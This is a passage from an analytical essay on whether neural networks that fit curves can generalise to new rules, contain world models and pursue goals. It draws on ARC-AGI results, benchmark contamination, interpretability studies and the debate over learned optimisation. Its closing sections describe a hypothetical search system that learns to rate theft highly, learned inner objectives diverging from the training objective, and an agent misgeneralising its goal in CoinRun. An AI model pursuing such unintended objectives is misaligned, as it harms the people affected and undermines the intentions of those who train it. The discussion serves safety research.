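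Chollet's own version of the objection is closer to the gap on the circle. He says that networks interpolate along a manifold, a curved surface that real data lie near. On this view, a network can handle new examples of the patterns it has learned, but fails when the right answer depends on a pattern missing from its training. We cannot determine from geometry whether that is true, because a system that follows the right rule can be correct far from its examples. A fair test of the objection must therefore use tasks with new rules.

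### A test made of new rules

Chollet published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then produce the matching output for a new grid.

Suppose the first input contains a red shape of five cells and a blue shape of two, and the output contains only the red shape. The rule could be "keep red". But in the second pair, the input contains a blue shape of six cells and a red shape of three, and the output contains only the blue shape, so that rule is wrong. "Keep the largest shape" fits both pairs. If the new grid has a green shape of four cells and a yellow shape of nine, the answer is the yellow shape alone.

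Every task in the second version of the test has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on unpublished tasks from the first version. In the second version, at least two untrained members of the public solved each task.

At first the results went as Chollet expected. He writes that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but that when they answered directly, their score on the first version rose only from zero to about 10%. In 2024 ARC Prize described the test as "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". That December, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. ARC Prize (2025) later described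 late 2024 as when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. Chollet saw signs of genuine fluid intelligence in o3, but he thought its methods were more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than nimble human reasoning.

The foundation then released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 also uses grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games completed.

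| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, costliest setting | December 2024 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

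TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that users were complaining of faults. If the model did not use the standard harness, its score is only 0.1 points above the earlier record.

### The same model with a better memory

A harness is the program that runs a model through a test, showing it the state of the game and passing on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of Sol's low score to the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries,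 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

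The adapter changed the input to the fitted function but not the function itself. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also learn slowly, so the adapter score is probably a better guide to how well the system can learn a new game. The standard score is more useful for comparing developers. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under the standard conditions, which Astra has not fully done.

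### Search, practice or generalisation

A high score might come from brute force. As Chollet notes, someone with enough computing power could solve an ARC task by trying every possible program until one reproduces the examples. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system that searches for programs without a neural network, guided by hand-made pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Search alone can therefore solve some of the tasks, but the system's score is far below 92.5%.

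In ARC-AGI-3, a system that relies on blind trial and error takes extra actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median among the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Long private deliberation does not seem essential either, because Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

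Astra may still have searched through possible moves internally or in its notes, which used shorthand to record positions, the effects of controls and planned moves. But people also try out moves in their heads before making them. Search at test time counts against a system only if it replaces understanding of the rules, and a blind search would have taken more moves than Astra used.

Chollet groups chain of thought with other methods he calls test-time adaptation, such as test-time training, in which the system adjusts some of its parameters using the examples in the task. He regards all of these as a departure from classic deep learning, and the 10% scores support his view of models that answer directly. But a chain of thought leaves the parameters frozen, so if a model can work out a new rule this way, frozen parameters do not prevent adaptation. His argument about arithmetic has the same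 weakness. He argues that networks are a poor fit for step-by-step procedures and cites their mistakes in adding numbers, but Malach's simple network multiplied four-digit numbers quite reliably once it had learned to write out the steps.

Developers can also prepare for a test without knowing its questions. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and answering took a little over four hours in total on a single graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. A small network fitted to one kind of puzzle can therefore get a score that once looked like a sign of general reasoning.

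o3 fell even further, from 88% on the first version to 3.0% on the second. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because untrained people could do both. Sol's drop from 92.5% to 7.8% in the same month looks just as bad, but is weaker evidence, since so much of it disappeared when OpenAI changed the harness.

How much Astra practised on similar games is not public. Even if it practised a great deal, the rules of the unpublished games were new to it. Its result seems to show what Chollet calls broad generalisation, the ability to cope with unforeseen situations within one broad domain of tasks. It is less clear that the result shows extreme generalisation, because the games share a format, and ARC Prize describes them as deterministic, with closed-ended goals and a narrow scope.

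### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by reporting the best scores only on unpublished tasks. This defence is imperfect, because testing a commercial model involves sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Still, the risk is much greater for tests that anyone can download.

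SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, using each project's own tests to check the result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

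Landgrebe and Smith use this audit against people who think rising scores refute their impossibility argument. If the test has leaked into the training data, they say, a good score shows that a model can interpolate within known data, not that it can adapt to anything new. They add that when researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

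The audit does undermine SWE-bench Verified, but memorised solutions make a score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. The 138 problems were about 28% of the test, so the flawed ones were about 16%. If a model could not pass any of these without having seen the reference solution, its score without memorisation could not exceed about 84%. The top scores that Landgrebe and Smith mention were near 80%, so they could reflect memorisation, real skill close to that limit, or both.

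A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code. Leading models scored about 23% at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They also accept that flawed tests do not show that machines lack an ability, and think the audits only weaken the evidence for general intelligence.

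### Predictions that could have failed

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests that developers cannot see in advance or optimise for, and that examiners continually renew. ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games come fairly close to this description. Astra's scores count against the prediction. They appeared about a month before the paper, which does not discuss them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply, correctly, that the games do not change continually and are much simpler than life. But sequences of play in an unpublished game are still absent from the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith say machines cannot handle such sequences.

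Chollet also risked being proved wrong when he wrote that a language model is helpless if a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near 0.5%, but the best score on the standard harness rose to 62.7% within six months, so the claim that fitted systems are helpless with new rules now looks wrong. If scores had stayed near 0.5% while developers added more data, larger models and longer chains of thought, he would have had strong support.

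His point about efficiency holds up better. The action count measures only experience inside a game, whereas his ratio includes everything a system learned beforehand, and he estimates that gradient descent needs many orders of magnitude more data than people do. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, but the remark is old and was not a response to Astra. ARC Prize's September post, which he reviewed before publication, is probably closest to his current view. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is generally intelligent.

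Defenders of curve fitting risk the most on the first score on a new kind of test, before developers have had time to prepare. ARC Prize is considering how its next test could measure open-ended innovation. If models with a good memory start near zero on it while untrained people do well, that would suggest that training has been covering one format after another, as Chollet's database comparison implies. If the models do well from the first day, it will be much harder to attribute their success to preparation.

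## Whether fitted networks contain models of the world

A world model is information inside a system from which one can predict how actions will affect the environment. A system that does well in an unfamiliar game, for example, may have learned how the game responds to each move. Some researchers have doubted that intelligent systems need a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could manage by sensing and reacting. Curve fitting might seem to support his view, because engineers can train a policy to choose good actions without requiring it to predict their effects.

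People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it covers learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict the next observation, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. This looseness causes some of the disagreement over the evidence. A network might represent the current state of its environment, such as the pieces on a board, without representing how actions change it. It might also predict those changes without having found the laws behind them.

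### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always observes the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. The probability of each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The full list of these probabilities describes how the environment works, and Richens and colleagues count any good approximation to it as a world model.

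The agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as the history so far. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the largest number of subgoals on any route to achieving it. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time.

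Suppose a robot's attempt to pick up a cup succeeds with probability 0.7, and we want to find that number just by watching which goals the robot pursues. Each attempt is the same fixed action, so the robot can't fail on purpose, and it can always return to the starting position and try again. We offer it two ways to reach its goal:

- Turn left first, then make ten attempts with at most r successes.
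- Turn right first, then make ten attempts with more than r successes.

The first move shows which alternative the robot has chosen. We repeat the question with different values of r:

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 7, so the probability of picking up the cup must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at r = 70 and narrow the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. We can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to get the full list of probabilities.

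An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, for example, the robot could choose either alternative at r = 6 or r = 7, because the worse one still has more than half the chance of the better one. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is nevertheless at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the bound rises to about 0.2, but if the agent does that well on goals of depth 10,001, the bound falls to 0.02. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a great deal if it does better than chance would allow on very long tasks. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error could be nearly five times as large as P.

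The result also applies only to agents with goals of more than one step. An agent that cares only about the next moment has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices.

They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more capable. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

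### Agents that act at random or cannot see

The original theorem covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act partly at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the better one's chance of success, yet nothing about the cup can be inferred from its choices.

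The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. If the robot is blind, for example, and can't tell whether it is holding the cup, its goals still refer to what really happens. The goals have no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it has made its ten attempts, and the only decision that matters is whether to turn left or right at the start. To decide well, it must know how likely the cup is to end up in its hand, even though it may reach the goal without ever knowing it.

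This is an unusual kind of competence. Cifuentes points out that if we define the goals by what the agent observes, a blind agent can perform perfectly without knowing its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension therefore shows less about ordinary agents with limited information than its title suggests.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Many sequences satisfy "at most seven successes in ten", but a choice between two particular sequences is enough. Suppose we ask an agent to choose between one success in one attempt and k failures in a row. If the chance of success is 0.2, a perfect agent chooses the failures up to k = 7, where their chance is 21%, and the single success from k = 8, where the chance of the failures is 17%. From this switch, we can infer that the unknown probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. We can make the estimate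 as precise as we like by also asking about longer runs of successes.

### What kind of model the theorem guarantees

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning. Someone who can query the policy can calculate the model's probabilities, but these probabilities need not appear anywhere inside the agent. In principle, an enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. Such a table would be a world model in the sense that it contains the right information, but it would hardly understand anything.

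The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that fails to meet the performance bound, as probably every existing system does on some goals. Such an agent may know a lot about its environment but plan badly, and its choices would then reflect only part of what it knows. And the theorem excludes irreversible mistakes, which are possible in real environments.

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem on causal models applies to agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Here the environment stays the same and only the goals change, so the agent needs less knowledge. It can predict perfectly how two variables will develop together without knowing which of them affects the other.

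Even so, the result is stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often quote for the same purpose. That theorem supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that the best controller doesn't act at random, which would be true even of a controller that always does the same thing.

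Like the 2024 theorem, this one holds however engineers design or train the agent, which helps defenders of curve fitting. But it also implies that training a sufficiently capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human life, no agent could be reliable at long tasks that depend on all of human life.

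### Addition as rotation

Researchers can also look for a model inside a trained network. One of the clearest cases is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 as the fixed number, there are 12,769 possible pairs, and Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60% of them. It soon got almost all of those right but kept failing on the rest. Much later in training, its score on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

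Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, where a and b are the inputs and ω is a fixed angle:

1. Turn a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and do the same for b.
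2. Combine them with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.

A single angle barely separates the right answer from its neighbors. If each step of 1 is 1/113 of a turn, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. With a second circle, on which each step is 40/113 of a turn, the right answer scores 2 and an answer off by one scores 0.39, but an answer off by three still scores 1.91. Adding more circles makes the right answer stand out more. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks in the 2023 study used between three and eight circles.

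Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the calculation and checking how the network's performance changed. They also found that gradual changes inside the network preceded the sudden improvement in the test score. The network first memorised the training pairs, then slowly formed the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Freeborn notes that training included a penalty on large weights, without which networks can stay in the memorising phase indefinitely.

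*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does the sums with pictures of the numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* points out that changes in the training settings can lead to mechanisms other than the circular method.

Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all the possible frequencies at once, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the networks with the wrong mathematical tool. When the fixed number is prime, the powers of a suitable number leave every remainder except zero. With 7, for example, the powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are second and third in this list, we add two and three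 and take the fifth entry, 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves remainder 5. The network does something equivalent, turning multiplication into addition, and its internal structure looks simple when researchers analyse it in those terms.

These experiments show that fitting can produce a general rule from examples, even in a network that first memorised them. But the "world" here is a finite table with one very simple pattern, and nothing in it changes or responds to actions.

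### A board inside a game predictor

Othello is closer to an environment. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so its legality depends on discs all over the board.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li and colleagues, describes a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), it had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four centre squares are full at the start). It was trained to predict a legal next move in games made up of random legal moves. It did so very reliably in new games, even when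 the researchers had removed large parts of the tree of possible games from its training data.

To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained a second, small network called a probe. The probe had to identify the contents of each square from the numbers inside the first network partway through its calculation. Freeborn reports that the best error rates were about 2%, or a little over one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so the probe had not worked out the board by itself.

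A probe can recover information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers. They kept the list of moves the same but adjusted the numbers until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on that board. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the network can't have been reproducing similar games from its training data.

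Later work showed that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The original probe tested for black and white discs, but Freeborn describes a 2023 analysis by Neel Nanda in which the network's distinction was closer to "mine" and "theirs", which swap with every turn. Even a linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, recovers the board accurately when it tests for this distinction instead. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven models learned similar features of the board, with accuracy of up to 99% in a test that linked the features to the board without labelled examples.

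Together, the probes and the alterations are strong evidence that training on sequences alone can produce an internal record of a hidden state. This record would not count as a world model under Richens and colleagues' definition, because it describes the board at one moment and not how moves change it. The network has to compute the effects of the moves so far to predict legal moves, but the experiments don't show that it can compute the effects of a move that hasn't been made, which planning would require.

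### Good orbits and bad physics

A network can also predict its environment very well without finding the law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tests this on planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both can predict where a planet will be next week. But if the star's mass suddenly doubled, the planet would leave its old ellipse, and Newton's law could still predict its path with only the value for the mass changed.

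Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on the planet. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. They searched for the formula that best described its force predictions and found a nonsensical law.

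More data did not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even when a transformer the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was trained on up to 20 billion tokens. For most purposes, that would be far more data than such a simple law should require.

The multiplication networks looked disorderly until someone found the right way to analyse them, and this network may likewise have contained Newton's law in a form that the extra training did not bring out. But that defence is weaker here, because Vafa and colleagues judged the network by its predictions, not its internal structure. They gave it examples of the quantity they wanted, and it still extrapolated wrongly. Even if the law was somewhere in the network, the network could not readily use it for a related task.

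The failure may be less surprising than it sounds. A planet circling a star repeats the same ellipse, and the loss measures only the accuracy of the predicted positions. Once a network has identified the ellipse and the timing, learning the force would not lower the loss. This result does not conflict with the 2025 theorem, because the network had no goals to choose between and never acted on a planet. The study shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a network has found the law behind them.

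Freeborn collects further evidence on the sceptical side. In one example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, whereas people would find the rule from a few examples. If the numbers are in binary, the network fails on odd ones because every even number ends in 0, so it never had to produce a final 1 in training.

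Arithmetic in language models is a less artificial case. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined the models' internal mechanisms and found neither memorised sums nor a general method of addition. The models relied on what they call a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that usually combine to give the right answer. For example, knowing that two even numbers have an even sum eliminates odd answers but leaves many even ones. Other researchers have found image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph, which work on pictures like those in training but fail on others.

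### Understanding in pieces

Freeborn's explanation for this mixed record is that networks often understand what they model, but in a fractured way. He calls the kind of understanding he has in mind systematic, and gives four conditions for it:

- The system contains a model that is good enough for some purpose.
- The model tracks a property of its target without memorising it.
- Stable rules connect the parts of the model to the target. He calls these bridge principles, and one example is the rule that a certain token stands for a certain square of the Othello board.
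- The system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn uses information theory to make the condition about memorising precise. A system has found a pattern only if describing the pattern and whatever it leaves out takes fewer bits than listing the data. Listing all 12,769 answers in the modular addition task takes about 87,000 bits, whereas the rule that generates them fits in one short line of code. The very large table that would satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues fails this condition because it lists what to do in every case. Freeborn's definition therefore requires more than their theorem guarantees, though it doesn't require consciousness or anything like human thought.

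In one of his four worked cases, Freeborn imagines giving a curve-fitting machine the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data Kepler worked from. The first version of the system takes a date as input and fits the planet's position in the sky directly. It reproduces the observed positions, fills in positions for the dates between them, and captures regularities such as the times when Mars seems to move backwards. But it cannot express the shape of the orbit, because it only fits a curve to the planet's position in the sky.

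In the second version, the fitted numbers describe an orbit around the Sun, and fixed geometry converts the orbit into positions in the sky. This version found an eccentricity of about 0.096, where 0 is a perfect circle, and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. By Freeborn's standard, it understands more than the first version because many observations follow from a few quantities.

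But Freeborn had already assumed that the planets orbit the Sun in ellipses and sweep out equal areas in equal times. The system only had to find the right ellipse, and he acknowledges that one may wonder how much credit the fitting deserves. He replies that Kepler did not search through all possible curves either. That is true, but Kepler had to decide which curves to consider, which was arguably the harder part of his achievement.

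Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that networks tend to capture real regularities in separate pieces that work locally, and seldom unite them under a few reusable principles. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the system being modelled. A small change to an input can change which piece handles it and produce very different behaviour. Freeborn expects this for three reasons: flexible networks can represent patchworks as easily as unified rules, gradient descent often finds a patchwork first, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to replace it.

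### How well the hypothesis fits

The orbit study fits the hypothesis well, because the transformer learned real regularities in the motion of planets that did not carry over to forces. The heuristics language models use for arithmetic also fit, since each is a partly right rule that does not amount to addition.

Modular addition is an exception, at least at the end of training. The network began by memorising separate answers and finished with one method for every pair of numbers. Freeborn attributes the change to the penalty on large weights, which pushed the network towards simpler solutions, and to the task having a simple rule that the network could represent. The Othello network is an intermediate case. Its record of the board was slightly inaccurate, but it worked even for impossible boards, which a collection of narrow tricks probably would not have done.

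The multiplication and Othello results also pose a problem for the claim about mismatched variables. In both cases, researchers first saw a complicated representation and later found a simple one by changing their own description. Freeborn acknowledges this for Othello. An internal model that looks untidy may look tidy in another set of variables, so its appearance isn't enough to show that it is a patchwork. Tests of behaviour in new conditions, like the one on forces, are therefore better evidence of fracture.

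The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Freeborn says that networks often end up with fractured understanding but allows that some do better, so neither a success like modular addition nor a failure like the orbits could count decisively against it. His account of when a general rule replaces the fragments is easier to test. If he is right, the same kind of transformer should learn Newton's law from the same kind of orbits once its design or training favours simple laws strongly enough. *From Kepler to Newton* also tries to explain through inductive biases why the forces failed to emerge.

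Fractured understanding would not by itself distinguish networks from people. Freeborn observes that a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. Much of what people know about walking, language or chess is similarly tied to familiar conditions and hard to put into words. But the physicist can also write down the equations, work out how a ball falls on the Moon, and practise accordingly.

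The theorem about agents limits how fractured a general system could be. It allows a patchwork of local rules if together they predict correctly everywhere. If some of the rules are badly wrong about what actions do, the agent must fall short of the required success rate on some goals, perhaps very long ones. For example, an agent that learned only the usual orbits could do well for years and then fail the first time it had to steer a spacecraft between them.

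## Whether a fitted function can pursue goals

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that already receives goals and acts on them. It doesn't explain how fitting a function to data could produce such an agent. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected results and changes them when circumstances change. A driver heading for the station takes another street if roadworks close the usual one, whereas a toy car that repeats a fixed series of turns hits the barrier.

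Many well-designed things have no goals in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people optimised its shape, but a passage quoted in *Selection vs Control* points out that the cap runs no optimisation algorithm itself. A thermostat comes a little closer, since it has a sensor and responds when the temperature drifts, but it doesn't work out what its responses will do. If an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would make a cold room colder.

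### A line does not contain its loss

Zack Davis wrote *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky had warned that training a network very hard on an exact loss function does not give it an explicit copy of that loss to pursue in new conditions. He compared this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants without making that people's explicit aim. Davis agrees, but he is puzzled that anyone would want the network to contain such a copy.

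His example is a line fitted by squared error, but fitting a single constant shows the same thing more simply. Suppose the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The constant with the lowest average squared error is 2, the mean, while the one with the lowest average absolute error is 0, the median. The choice of loss affects the result, but the result is only a number and contains no measure of error. If the outputs all changed to 5, a constant fitted by squared error would stay at 2 until somebody ran the fitting procedure again, so if anything here pursues low error, it is the procedure.

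Davis therefore doubts that training will produce an agent inside a network. He thinks someone is more likely to build one on purpose, with function approximators as parts. In the Atari system, programmers wrote the rule that picks the move the network rates highest, and in AlphaGo they wrote the search that looks ahead. Davis repeats a joke by the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

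Davis doesn't conclude that such systems are safe. Suppose a system like AlphaGo operated in the real world, with a network that estimated how much money each action would add to a bank account. If the search came across theft and it raised the balance, the network would learn to rate theft highly and the system would steal more. The designers would have fitted the wrong function, even though the network had no hidden aim and generalised just as they would expect.

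The thieving system is goal-directed by the definition above, because it picks actions for their expected effect on the account. So even on Davis's view, a system built around fitted functions can pursue goals. He only doubts that a network would start doing so by itself, and he concedes that he can't rule it out.

### What a perfect fit is optimal for

A commenter on Davis's essay thought the dispute was mostly about the word "loss", which Davis uses for a general formula such as squared error and Yudkowsky uses for the formula together with the training data. In Yudkowsky's sense, a network that represented its loss would be useful. If people have rated thousands of outcomes as good or bad, those ratings are part of the loss, so the network would capture the difference between good and bad outcomes.

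In a longer reply, a commenter argued that Davis was wrong to call the question meaningless, and that Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that even a perfect fit guarantees nothing about what the network optimises. The commenter treated the loss and the data together as an environment that supplies random examples, and the network as a policy that acts by producing outputs. On this view, a network with the lowest possible loss is an optimal policy, and its utility function, meaning the score it assigns to outcomes, is the loss with the sign reversed. Decision theorists usually say that an agent has a utility function if it makes the choices that would maximise that function, whatever goes on inside it. By this standard, the constant 2 has the goal of low squared error on its five examples.

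The same commenter acknowledged that this settles little. Yudkowsky had written about explicit internal representations, which a definition based on behaviour ignores. Training also achieves a low loss rather than the lowest possible one. And the argument covers only the training distribution; outside it, we have to rely on the network's inductive bias.

The argument is also weaker than it sounds because any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, such as one that awards a point for behaving that way. A perfect fit is likewise optimal for many losses at once. The line 2x + 1 passes through the points 1, 3 and 5 from the start of this report, so it minimises the squared error, the absolute error and every other sensible measure of error on them. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour on those points which of these it is "trying" to reduce.

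The writer Gwern objected to the example of the line, arguing that the points on a line can stand for anything, including suitably encoded optimisation algorithms. Some geometric object inside a network could therefore represent squared-error minimisation after all, in his view. He also noted that language models can write code for new reward functions on request. This shows that a network can represent a loss as subject matter, just as it can represent the rules of Othello, but it is weaker evidence that the network's own behaviour depends on such a representation.

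### Functions that compute by searching

Responding to Gallagher's joke about the cars, another reader pointed out that the phrase "function approximator" leaves out how the network calculates its function. Good chess seems to require some looking ahead, such as working out that if I move here, my opponent may move there, and then I can take the rook. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the network towards better play, so it may produce a network that does some of this looking ahead internally, without anyone having written a search program into it.

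The number of situations a network may face is one reason to take seriously the idea that a fitted function can pursue goals. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so no network can store a good move for each. With the same number of parameters, a compact procedure for working out the consequences of moves could cover far more positions than a list of stored moves could.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Engineers choose the loss, but if training produces such a system, its search uses a separate objective, whichever one happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely when tasks are too varied for a separate response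 to each, and when training favours compact functions. They suggest that engineers could make it less likely by supplying a search program themselves, as AlphaGo's engineers did.

The two objectives can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level, so which one the agent learned depended on its inductive bias.

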